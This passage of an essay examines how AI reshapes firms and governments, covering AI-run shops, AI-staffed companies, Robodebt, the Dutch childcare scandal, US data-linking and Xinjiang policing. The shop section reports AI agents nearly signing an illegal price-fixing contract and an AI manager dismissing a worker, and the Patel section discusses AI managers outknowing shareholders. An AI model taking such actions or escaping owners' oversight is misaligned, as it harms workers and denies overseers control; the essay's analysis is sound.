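Klein and Wieczorek haven't tested their prediction on data about company sizes. Their early evidence is limited, consisting mostly of reports that developers can now connect new tools with little work. Connecting tools is only one of the costs of dealing with an outside supplier. They also founded a company, Mantix, that builds software for this market. They disclose the connection, and it doesn't make their reasoning wrong.

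In an Anthropic experiment, Claude agents traded goods on behalf of the company's staff, and one offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Few people would pay somebody to negotiate over such a sum, but agents might make negotiation cheap enough for many small trades to be worthwhile for the first time. These trades were between colleagues, so they are weaker evidence about contracts between strangers, where one side may not deliver. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents lack the systems of identification and registration that let people and companies sue one another. Until lawmakers settle who is liable when an agent breaks a contract, a company may prefer to do the work in-house.

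### A company made of copies

Hadfield and Koh also ask what would limit the growth of a company staffed by AI agents. Economists usually cite human limits to explain why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. People can pass on only part of what they know, they may shirk when nobody is watching, and each layer of management adds cost. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers might be able to train them not to shirk. Each agent's work also produces data that can improve all the others, which favours companies that already have many agents.

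Such a company might also expand into unrelated industries if skills learned in one field carry over to another. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which falling organisational costs cause an economy to shift suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate in almost every industry. They add that a large firm doesn't necessarily have the power to raise prices, and that the effect on consumers remains unclear.

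In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel of the Dwarkesh Podcast imagines an extreme case, in which Google runs on copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the software and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what they learn, and Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for its decisions. Google could also copy successful teams along with their culture, which no human company can do. Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

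In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the company Patel describes has no reason for local ownership. Headquarters has enough capacity for all the units, the knowledge is easy to move, and there are no human managers whose motivation could suffer. This conclusion depends on the AI copies of managers sharing the company's aims. Patel says that employees' private aims would no longer conflict with the company's profit, but copying a manager's skill also copies any wrong aims.

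Copies of an AI system also share the same faults, which become more dangerous at this scale. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, in which shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. A group of 30,000 different managers is more likely than a group of copies to include someone who notices a bad plan.

Patel raises two objections himself. The first, from the writer Gwern Branwen, is that internal planning needs an outside test. A company can simulate its customers in great detail and still be wrong about what they will buy, and profits and losses reveal the error. If one firm absorbed the whole economy, it would lose that test. Patel therefore expects much larger firms but doesn't think it's inevitable that one will take over the economy.

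His second objection is that shareholders would still know about as little as they do now, while the AI managers would know almost everything about the company. The conflict of interest between managers and staff would disappear, but a stronger form of it would appear between owners and managers.

### AI agents that ran shops

Small experiments have begun to test parts of this account. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius and running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. It found unusual products quickly, but turned down a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Customers talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money.

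The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss became rare. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times that number.

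This was a small test of Patel's idea, since Cash and Claudius ran on the same model. Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots, and suspected that the shop became profitable despite its chief executive. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions months ahead, both agents were ready to sign. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such deals.

A separate agent for designing merchandise worked better, partly because it had a clearly different job. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures over the same months, the results don't show how much each contributed. But they suggest that an extra layer of management adds little if the manager has the same weaknesses as the agent it supervises.

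In 2026 Andon Labs moved to businesses with human employees. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handled hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while people greeted customers and filled the shelves. The staff had much the same role as a Mrs. Fields manager, except that Luna made the plan they followed.

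Luna made scheduling mistakes and ordered far too much of some goods. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna needed to be reminded of the lateness policy it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a visitor's September account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

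The AI manager of a café in Stockholm had similar trouble with memory. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed the agent's limited context window, which no longer held its old orders. In its first month or so, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, part of it on setup.

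These failures weaken the case for handing over all the decisions at once, since the agents did well at some and badly at others. A company could let an agent find suppliers and apply for permits while a person approved unusually large orders. The failures don't show that AI can't manage a shop, though. A searchable list of past orders would probably have prevented the surplus of gloves, and a human-run café can also lose money in its first month.

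The newest trial used much stronger models but gave them little time. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 lost money. The results page, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, shows two sales and a $503 loss for a service that prints funeral programmes, and one sale and a $104 loss for a translation service.

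GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. An agent that spent none of its $1,000 would have ranked higher. Few human founders make a profit within 77 hours, so the test is weak evidence of whether these businesses could have succeeded over a year. It also tested finding customers for a new idea, which is a different task from coordinating a chain that already has customers and records.

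### Companies that adopt AI

None of these trials shows what happens when an existing company adopts AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig left the question of whether such companies centralise their decisions to further research. Much of their evidence is about older information technology. Companies that invested heavily in it grew much more in sales than in staff. A company can therefore grow by one measure while shrinking by another. Klein and Wieczorek give the example of the messaging service WhatsApp, which had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users when Facebook bought it in 2014.

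Not all the older evidence on decision rights favours centralisation. Klein and Wieczorek cite a 2000 study, co-written by Brynjolfsson himself, that documented decentralisation driven by information technology. They also cite research in which an AI assistant raised workers' productivity by 14% on average, and by 34% among novices, by spreading the methods of the best staff. Although this knowledge was codified, it went to the people doing the job. A company could respond by trusting novices with harder decisions, or by concluding that it no longer needs experienced staff to make them.

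To find out which response is more common, researchers would need to follow the same companies before and after they adopt AI. They could record how much branch managers may spend without permission and how often they overrule the software, along with sales, staff numbers and the share of work the company buys from others. Staff numbers alone would be a poor guide, because a hospital group that closes its laundry may have automated the washing or hired an outside firm, and in either case its storekeepers may have more authority than before or none at all.

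## Government offices: linked databases and automated decisions

A wrong record can do more damage in government than in most companies. A customer who dislikes a café can go to another one, but someone who claims a benefit, pays tax or applies for a visa has only one office to deal with, and that office can stop her income or take money from her wages.

Government offices go through the same stages as the hospital buyer. A benefits office collects a claim form, combines it with records from employers and the tax office, decides what it owes, sends a payment or a demand, and may check the case again later. Tax offices compare returns with what banks and employers report. Immigration staff compare an application with entry records, and police look up a number plate before deciding whether to stop a car.

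Software can contribute to a decision in two ways. It can apply a legal rule, such as an income limit, to the facts on record. It can also use past cases to estimate how likely a person is to have broken a rule. A high estimate may be a reason to review her file, but it does not prove that she broke a rule.

### From the caseworker to the designer

Officials who deal with the public used to have a good deal of discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) argued that computers were moving this discretion to system analysts and software designers. In some large agencies, they had become the key decision-makers, and the officials who handled individual cases had vanished.

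If a parent forgets to sign one page of a benefit claim, a caseworker who notices can phone her. The designer of an automated system must decide in advance what happens to every unsigned page, and if they choose rejection, everyone who forgets to sign loses the benefit. The designer may not realise that this is a legal decision, because it appears on screen as a setting for an empty field.

Automation has the advantage that identical claims get identical answers, regardless of bribes or the applicant's accent. But a system designer who misreads the law can harm every claimant in the country, not just the people on one caseworker's list.

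### What a flag is worth

Predictions cause a further problem when they concern something rare. Suppose an office pays benefits to 10 million people, 1% of whom are committing fraud. Its test flags 95% of the guilty (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the innocent (its specificity).

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95,000 | 495,000 | 590,000 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 9,405,000 | 9,410,000 |
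| Total | 100,000 | 9,900,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 95,000 of the 590,000 flags, or 16%, are correct. The test wrongly flags just 5% of innocent people, but there are 99 innocent people for every guilty one.

A flagged person is probably innocent, so to be fair the office should keep paying her while it investigates, tell her what raised the suspicion and look for evidence that the test did not use. A second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would leave 90,250 guilty and 24,750 innocent people flagged, so 78% of the remaining flags would be correct.

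The burden of proof matters just as much. Suppose the office writes to each flagged person asking her to prove her innocence, and treats failure to reply as guilt. If 10% of the innocent people do not reply, because they have moved, fallen ill or thrown away old payslips, 49,500 people will lose money they were entitled to. If the office has to prove its case, no one loses money just for failing to reply.

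Investigating 590,000 cases properly, at two hours each, would take about 700 people a full year. An office that bought the software to save staff will be tempted to rely on the letters instead.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, the Department of Human Services, wanted to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, compared the income claimants had reported with their annual income in tax records and raised debts where the two did not match.

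Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax figure covered a whole year, so the software averaged it over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. She then loses the job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. Her A$26,000 averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount in each fortnight when she was on benefits.

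The error was easy to foresee. An expert who reported to the inquiry explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging relied on the assumption that earnings were steady through the year. This was unlikely for many people without standard full-time jobs, and especially for students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year.

The claimant then had to explain the difference. A critic quoted in LSJ, an Australian law magazine, said the scheme shifted the burden of proof from the welfare agency onto the people who had received payments. A student who no longer had payslips from five years earlier could be told to repay money she did not owe.

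In 2021, a Federal Court judge approved a class-action settlement over Robodebt. He estimated that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that mothers told the royal commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

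In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging in this way would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to cabinet said that no change was necessary. Once the scheme was running, members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled against debts based on averaging. An appeal by the government would have led to a published decision with wider influence, but it did not appeal and kept using the method in other cases. Officials also gave the national ombudsman a misleading account of their legal advice.

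Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept the scheme until November 2019. It then settled the class action and reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry's final report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Its 57 recommendations included creating a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

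### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office used both a harsh rule and a predictive model. Parents who used registered childcare received an allowance and paid part of the cost themselves. According to NL Times (2020), the office treated parents as fraudsters if they had paid too little or filled in a document wrongly. It stopped their allowance without giving reasons and reclaimed what it had already paid.

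Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year, the allowance covers 90% and the parents pay only €800 of their €1,000 share. The tax office could reclaim the entire €9,000 allowance. Under a proportionate rule, it would reclaim only €180, because the family would still be entitled to 90% of the €9,800 actually paid.

From 2013 a machine-learning model, simple by current standards, scored applications for risk and helped select which ones staff would examine. Having a nationality other than Dutch could raise the score. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled this unlawful. Staff who received a high-risk file were not told what had produced the score, so they had no specific suspicion to test and could easily take the score as evidence.

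The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of people between 2004 and 2019. Parents bore the burden of proof here too. Dutch News (2023) reports that many had no chance to appeal or apply for debt relief. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, although this figure does not show how many removals the debts caused.

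In 2017 a legal adviser at the tax office wrote in a memo that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on it, and parliament learned of the memo only in 2020. The national ombudsman also recommended compensation in 2017. But until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax office's strict reading of the law, which gave officials a reason to dismiss their critics.

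The parliamentary inquiry's report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), found violations of fundamental principles of the rule of law, AP reported. It was published that December, and the government resigned a month later. Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) lists ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges among those who had a role in what happened.

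### Which failures better AI would fix

Neither scandal depended on advanced AI. Robodebt's central error was dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, and the Dutch rule of full repayment could have ruined families even if officials had used paper files.

Better AI would reduce some kinds of error. If the test in the example above had 99.9% specificity, it would flag only 9,900 innocent people, and 91% of its flags would be right. A language model could also read an old payslip or a parent's letter and recognise an innocent mistake. In Australia, though, fortnightly payroll records would have removed most of the need for guesswork without any AI.

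Greater accuracy does not help when the rule being applied is unjust. A more accurate model would have found more Dutch parents who had underpaid by €200, and the tax office would have demanded the full allowance back from them too. An AI system that warned of illegality might not have helped either, because lawyers in both countries had given such warnings and their superiors had not acted.

Claimants could benefit from their own AI. A 2024 Dutch parliamentary inquiry found that digitisation and budget cuts had reduced the help available to people who struggled with forms (NL Times, *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"*, 2024). A chatbot that explains a letter, finds the missing payslip and drafts an objection could make it much easier to challenge an office's mistake. The office would still have to read the objection and be willing to change its decision.

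Using language models to decide cases would move discretion again. The model could treat the unsigned page as the sympathetic caseworker did, even if no designer had foreseen the problem. But a court can read a designer's rule and strike it down, while it is much harder to establish why a language model was lenient with one parent and not another.

### Using data to find people who need help

Records can also help a government find people it should be paying. During the Covid pandemic, Togo wanted to send cash to its poorest residents but had no up-to-date register of who they were. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers helped to build a substitute. They used satellite images to find the poorest districts. They then surveyed a sample of mobile phone users about their living standards and trained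 a model to predict poverty from patterns of phone use. They applied the model to other subscribers in those districts, and recipients got the money by phone.

The evaluation counted exclusion errors, meaning poor people whom the programme missed. The model made 4% to 21% fewer of these errors than the options the government had considered for choosing people by where they lived. It would have made 9% to 35% more than selecting people from a full register of households, but Togo had no such register and could not have compiled one quickly in a pandemic.

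The result depends on the consequences of the errors. A poor family that the model missed stayed as poor as before, which is a serious failure, but it did not receive a demand for €9,000. People without phones were also at a disadvantage. The case is good evidence that imperfect predictions can improve on a crude rule in an emergency, but much weaker evidence for using similar predictions to accuse people.

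### Joining federal records in the United States

US agencies hold records on almost everyone in the country, but in separate systems. In the 1960s, a proposal for a central federal data centre caused a public outcry that led to the Privacy Act of 1974. On 20 March 2025, President Trump signed an order to break down the divisions between agencies' systems. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) lists its aims as less duplication and better detection of fraud and overpayments. The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2025) directs agencies to give federal officials full access to unclassified records and requires "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

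The aim is reasonable, since an office can hardly stop payments to the dead without access to death records. But the GAO, the federal audit office, examined nine data sources that agencies may use to check eligibility and found quality problems in all of them. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, accepted that data sharing could bring benefits but warned of surveillance, misuse and security breaches. It preferred to build on pilot projects.

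The best-documented result concerns voters. The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE) was a 40-year-old tool for checking whether immigrants qualified for benefits. After a separate March 2025 order on elections, the Department of Homeland Security linked it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload whole voter rolls.

*League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) describes how a SAVE search works. A state uploads names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. The Social Security system returns whether each field matches and a citizenship code. If the code suggests the person is not a citizen and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches other federal systems and staff review the responses. Without that number, the automatic search ends and SAVE requests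 more information. Under the standard agreement, the state is to ask for proof of citizenship from any voter SAVE has not identified as a citizen.

The citizenship code is the weak point because it can be out of date. Suppose a woman gets her Social Security number as a foreign student in 2005 and becomes a citizen in 2015. She does not have to tell the Social Security Administration until she needs a new card or claims a benefit, so her record may still list her as an "alien student" when she registers to vote. The department warned in its own privacy documents that inaccurate data could produce false results.

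In its application to the Supreme Court, the government said that SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635, or about one in 2,270, as potential non-citizens (NPR, *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks*, 2026). Non-citizens on voter rolls are rare, so many of these flags could be wrong even though SAVE flagged fewer than 0.05% of the citizens it checked. In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the flagged voters had already proved their citizenship, according to The Washington Times (2026). If the same share held everywhere, the flags would include about 7,200 citizens. The true number could be higher, because other flagged voters may be citizens whom nobody had asked for proof.

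In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the expanded system for violating the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make rules. She found that states were removing citizens from the voter rolls because of inaccurate information. An appeals court voted two to one not to suspend her ruling but ordered a faster appeal, according to Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid*.

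On 25 September the Supreme Court temporarily allowed the government to resume using the system. The majority held that the earlier ruling prevented individual checks on voters that federal law permits even in the 90 days before an election. The three dissenting justices objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens, who might lose their registration or have to prove their citizenship before voting.

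Courts have split over other federal data too:

- **Social Security records.** The Supreme Court let the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, use them, as The Blaze's *Supreme Court hands DOGE and Trump two big victories* reports.
- **Education, Treasury and federal personnel records.** An appeals court lifted a ban on the same team's access by two votes to one, according to Fox News.
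- **Tax records.** In September 2026 an appeals court unanimously upheld a block on an agreement to share them with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Bramwell (2026), in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*. It found that the arrangement probably breaks the law, as Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* adds.
- **Welfare records.** Later that month a judge refused to stop the Department of Homeland Security from getting them, according to Moore (2026), in *Boasberg Hands Trump Admin a Win in Fight Over DHS Access*. In a similar case about aid recipients, a New York judge ruled that the challengers had not shown irreparable harm, as Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports.

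By late 2026, the government had joined many previously separate records, but it had no general legal permission to join all of them. Court orders can come too late, because it is easier for a judge to forbid further transfers than to make sure that nobody keeps or uses copies of data already shared. According to court filings described in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026), Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, improperly gave ICE data about millions of people, and ICE passed the data to Palantir.

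### Xinjiang's policing platform

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform connects databases to police action much more directly. Police in Xinjiang, a region where many Uyghurs and other Muslims live, have used it to decide whom to question and detain. Human Rights Watch obtained the platform's mobile app and had its code analysed for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

The platform combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. When the platform classed something as suspicious, the app sent an officer an instruction to investigate. The officer visited the person, searched her phone if necessary and added the results to her record. Reasons for suspicion included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and having certain foreign messaging apps.

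Much of this needed only simple rules. If someone drove a car registered to another person, for example, the platform could prompt an officer to find out why. The platform was powerful because it linked the databases to a large police force that acted on the results. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 security jobs advertised in Xinjiang in the year to mid-2017.

According to a government bulletin leaked as part of the *China Cables*, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform produced the names of 24,412 suspicious people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to centres for what the government calls education and training, and formally arrested or detained another 706. The government has described the centres as vocational schools that prevent terrorism, while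 former detainees have described them as prisons. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

The base-rate calculation is misleading here because it assumes that the office wants to leave innocent people alone. Most of the behaviour the app treated as suspicious was legal. More accurate software would have been better at identifying people who avoided their front doors, but the police would still have had no good reason to detain them.

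Since then, Chinese offices have begun to use language models, mostly for ordinary paperwork. In early 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The district said they cut document review time by 90%, but that figure doesn't measure whether residents got better decisions. In October 2025 the national government issued guidance telling government departments to use such models as assistants to officials.

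There is also some evidence of interest in using language models for surveillance. In an October 2025 report on misuse of its products, OpenAI described a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a warning system. The system would have compared the travel bookings of Uyghurs and others labelled high-risk with police records. OpenAI banned the account and had no evidence that anyone built the system. The ban would not stop the user from writing the proposal with a Chinese model run on their office's own computers.

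## What an organisation has to change to gain from AI

Shenzhen's Futian district said its "digital employees" cut document review time by 90%, but a resident has to wait for the whole procedure. Suppose a permit takes 20 days, including two days for reading the documents. Cutting the reading time by 90% would reduce the wait to 18.2 days. To reduce it to five days, the office would have to change who signs, which departments see the file and which steps the procedure includes. Economists call such changes organisational complements because they make a technology much more valuable.

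### Why electric motors took so long to pay off

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which powered the machines through overhead shafts and belts. When electric motors arrived, owners mostly added them to the equipment they had. In this "group drive" arrangement, one motor turned a section of shaft that drove several machines, so the machines had to stay near the shaft. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power.

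The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own electric motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant faster and with less doubling back. Buildings could be lighter and have a single storey, because their walls no longer held up heavy shafts. One department could change its layout without stopping the rest of the factory.

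For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and the gap widened in 13 of 14 industry groups.

Owners had good reasons to wait. Their old plants still worked, and electricity from power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914. David and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration. By the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave firms another reason to reorganise. We therefore can't tell from that decade how much of the gain came from redesigning factories.

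In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the electrification of factories to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. An office that adds a chatbot to an old procedure is much like a factory with group drive, in which one electric motor turned a shaft that powered several machines. The comparison is a poor guide to timing, because an office can replace its software far faster than a factory can replace its building, although the office's records, contracts and jobs take longer to change.

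### Why productivity can fall first

When an organisation adopts a new technology such as AI, measured productivity usually falls before it rises, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company's 100 staff make 100 units of output a year. The company then assigns ten of them to clean up its records, redesign procedures and train colleagues, and output falls to 90. Accountants don't record a better procedure as an asset, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the company has built something valuable. Two years later all 100 are back at their usual work and make 115 units. Measured productivity is now 15% higher than at the start, and part of that gain is a return on the earlier, unrecorded investment.

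The early loss in this example comes from what the accounts leave out, but factories also suffer real losses. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using US Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021. Plants that were one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.33% lower productivity. For plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had the skills for it, the estimated loss was about 44%, although the researchers don't expect digitally advanced businesses to lose nearly as much. Stocks of half-finished goods rose, and plants bought robots and shed workers, which suggests real disruption to production.

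On average, early adopters that survived went on to grow faster. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity over the four years. Older plants accounted for much of the loss, and about half of their loss came from abandoning structured management practices that had been working well.

The surveys predate the spread of language models. The researchers also don't know what year each plant adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts. Only 22.8% of plants reported using any AI in 2021, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

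### What has to change, and in what order

Before an AI agent can move stock between nine hospitals, the hospital group has to make somebody responsible for each record. The storekeepers might be responsible for the stock counts and the supply office for the product codes, and each would have to correct mistakes within two days. If nobody has to correct an entry, it can stay wrong for years even if many people read it, as the entry for the school at Minab did. McElheran and colleagues found that factories that used AI tended to have cloud computing and predictive analytics already, so AI may be easier to adopt once the data are in order.

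The group then has to decide who can approve what. If every transfer still needs three signatures, an agent will produce proposals faster than anyone can sign them, and the delay will move to the buyer's inbox. The 18th Airborne Corps had unusual freedom to make such decisions when it worked on Maven. According to Probasco, its contracts let the officer in charge set goals for each 90-day cycle instead of fixed requirements. He could have rival suppliers attempt the same task, and the main contractor could add or drop companies quickly.

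The corps redesigned its procedures by trying them out in regular exercises, which let soldiers change how they worked as the software changed. The exercises began with basic simulations, so most mistakes did little harm. A hospital group could likewise rehearse a shortage of one product at two hospitals before giving an agent control of supplies at all nine.

This work needed new roles, and Probasco found that the project relied on leaders who understood military operations, the technology and government purchasing. Engineers from the software companies worked beside soldiers in exercises and on deployments, teaching them the system and noting what frustrated them. Some companies took part at a loss, so other organisations may have to pay more for similar help.

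Staff can also build tools themselves. Charles Davis, a maintenance officer in an intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division, had never used the Army's data platforms before 2025, but has since built tools in Maven that combine the battalion's records of people, equipment and property. Commanders use them to see how ready the unit is to deploy, which the division must be able to do within 18 hours. DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools* reports that the tools have begun to spread to the brigade above. The battalion's leaders say the tools reduce monotonous staff work, but have given no figures. Such projects also multiply, and the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said his biggest problem was catching duplicated efforts in a force of more than a million people.

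Training has lagged behind the use of AI. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026) describes a week in which staff at Fort Leavenworth learned to teach others to use Maven. The week ended on 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began. The Army planned an eight-hour practical course for operators and a course on building tools with little or no programming. It also planned to teach Maven in the core curriculum for mid-career officers at its staff college and in its school for future commanders. Operators may be able to learn the software in eight hours, but to know when to doubt a recommendation they also need knowledge of the subject, such as what a school looks like from above.

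People who experiment also need secure computing. Garciga wants what he calls a "safe playground", with a fence and cameras. The Army briefly took a soldier's promotion-board tool offline to check that it met the rules. Such checks matter for tools like Davis's because a live summary of a unit's readiness would be just as useful to an enemy.

Finally, the people who use the system need a way to correct it. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had fallen. Switching off an algorithm protects the people who do it, but everyone else may go on using the faulty version. In the hospital group, a storekeeper's correction should go to the owner of the record, the system should mark the entry as disputed in the meantime, and the storekeeper should get an answer by a set date.

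### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

All these changes require people to make decisions, and cheaper AI may give them more to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction is filling in missing information, and judgment is deciding what matters and how much. Good data and human judgment are used together with prediction, so demand for them should rise as prediction gets cheaper, as demand for butter rises when bread gets cheaper.

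Suppose software estimates a 30% chance that the hospital group will run out of infusion lines, and enough extra stock to prevent this costs $6,000. Buying the stock makes sense if avoiding a shortage is worth more than $20,000. If better data lowered the estimate to 10%, the threshold would rise to $60,000. In both cases, somebody has to decide how much avoiding a cancelled operation is worth.

How much an organisation can automate then depends on its data and on how clearly it can state its aims:

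| | Plentiful data | Sparse or unreliable data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Automation works well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgment | People and AI work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

The Minab strike counts as a targeting error because the military had a definite aim but a wrong record. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect many such cases in war, since combat data are unreliable and an enemy facing good predictions will try to change the situation being predicted. A later version of their argument, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), concludes that relying more on AI will make people more important in war.

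Their argument is about software that predicts. An AI agent also makes plans and carries them out, making many small choices that used to require someone's judgment. Some of those choices are predictable. If a buyer has approved 400 transfers and refused 50, a model can learn to predict her answer to the next request, and in routine cases the prediction can replace her decision. That kind of judgment becomes cheaper as prediction does.

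Goldfarb and Lindsay note that when people can specify a judgment in advance, one decision can cover many cases, which encourages organisations to concentrate authority at the top. When cases vary too much for that, more people throughout the organisation have to use their own judgment. Better AI agents let a single decision cover more cases. This makes judgment more valuable for the people who set aims and settle new questions, but may make it less valuable for those who apply existing policy.

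New questions still seem hard for AI. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites a test by Pan and colleagues of decisions at "forks", where work can go in materially different directions. The AI models chose correctly 62.3% of the time on average when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21.0% of the time when it would emerge only after substantial further work. The test used software and research projects, and didn't measure how well people would have chosen in advance. Training and advice from earlier attempts improved the models' results, so this weakness may not last.

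### How many people one manager can lead

Farach uses such decisions to model the span of control. Each subordinate takes a share of a manager's time. AI can reduce the part that goes on routine coordination, but the rest, called f, goes on consequential decisions that still need a person. In a newsroom, for example, AI can draft routine reports while an editor still decides whether to publish a contested story. If c<sub>0</sub> is the share of time each subordinate takes before AI, the share afterwards is:

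c = f + (c<sub>0</sub> − f)/(1 + γK)

K is the amount of AI the company uses for coordination, and γ is how effectively that AI saves time. The largest possible span is 1/c. As K grows, c falls towards f, so the span can never exceed 1/f.

Suppose f is 0.02 and the reducible part starts at 0.08. Each subordinate takes up 48 minutes of the manager's 40-hour week with decisions and just over three hours with routine coordination, so the manager can lead ten people. Halving the reducible part raises the span to about 17, and removing it raises the span to 50.

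| Reducible share per subordinate | Span if f = 0 | If f = 0.02 | If f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 12.5 | 10 | 7.7 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 0 | No limit | 50 | 20 |

As each manager leads more people, the number of managers falls much faster than the number of layers. A company with 10,000 workers needs 1,111 managers in four layers if each manager leads ten people. If each leads about 17, it needs about 640, still in four layers, and if each leads 50, it needs 205 in three. A survey that counts only layers could therefore miss the loss of hundreds of management posts.

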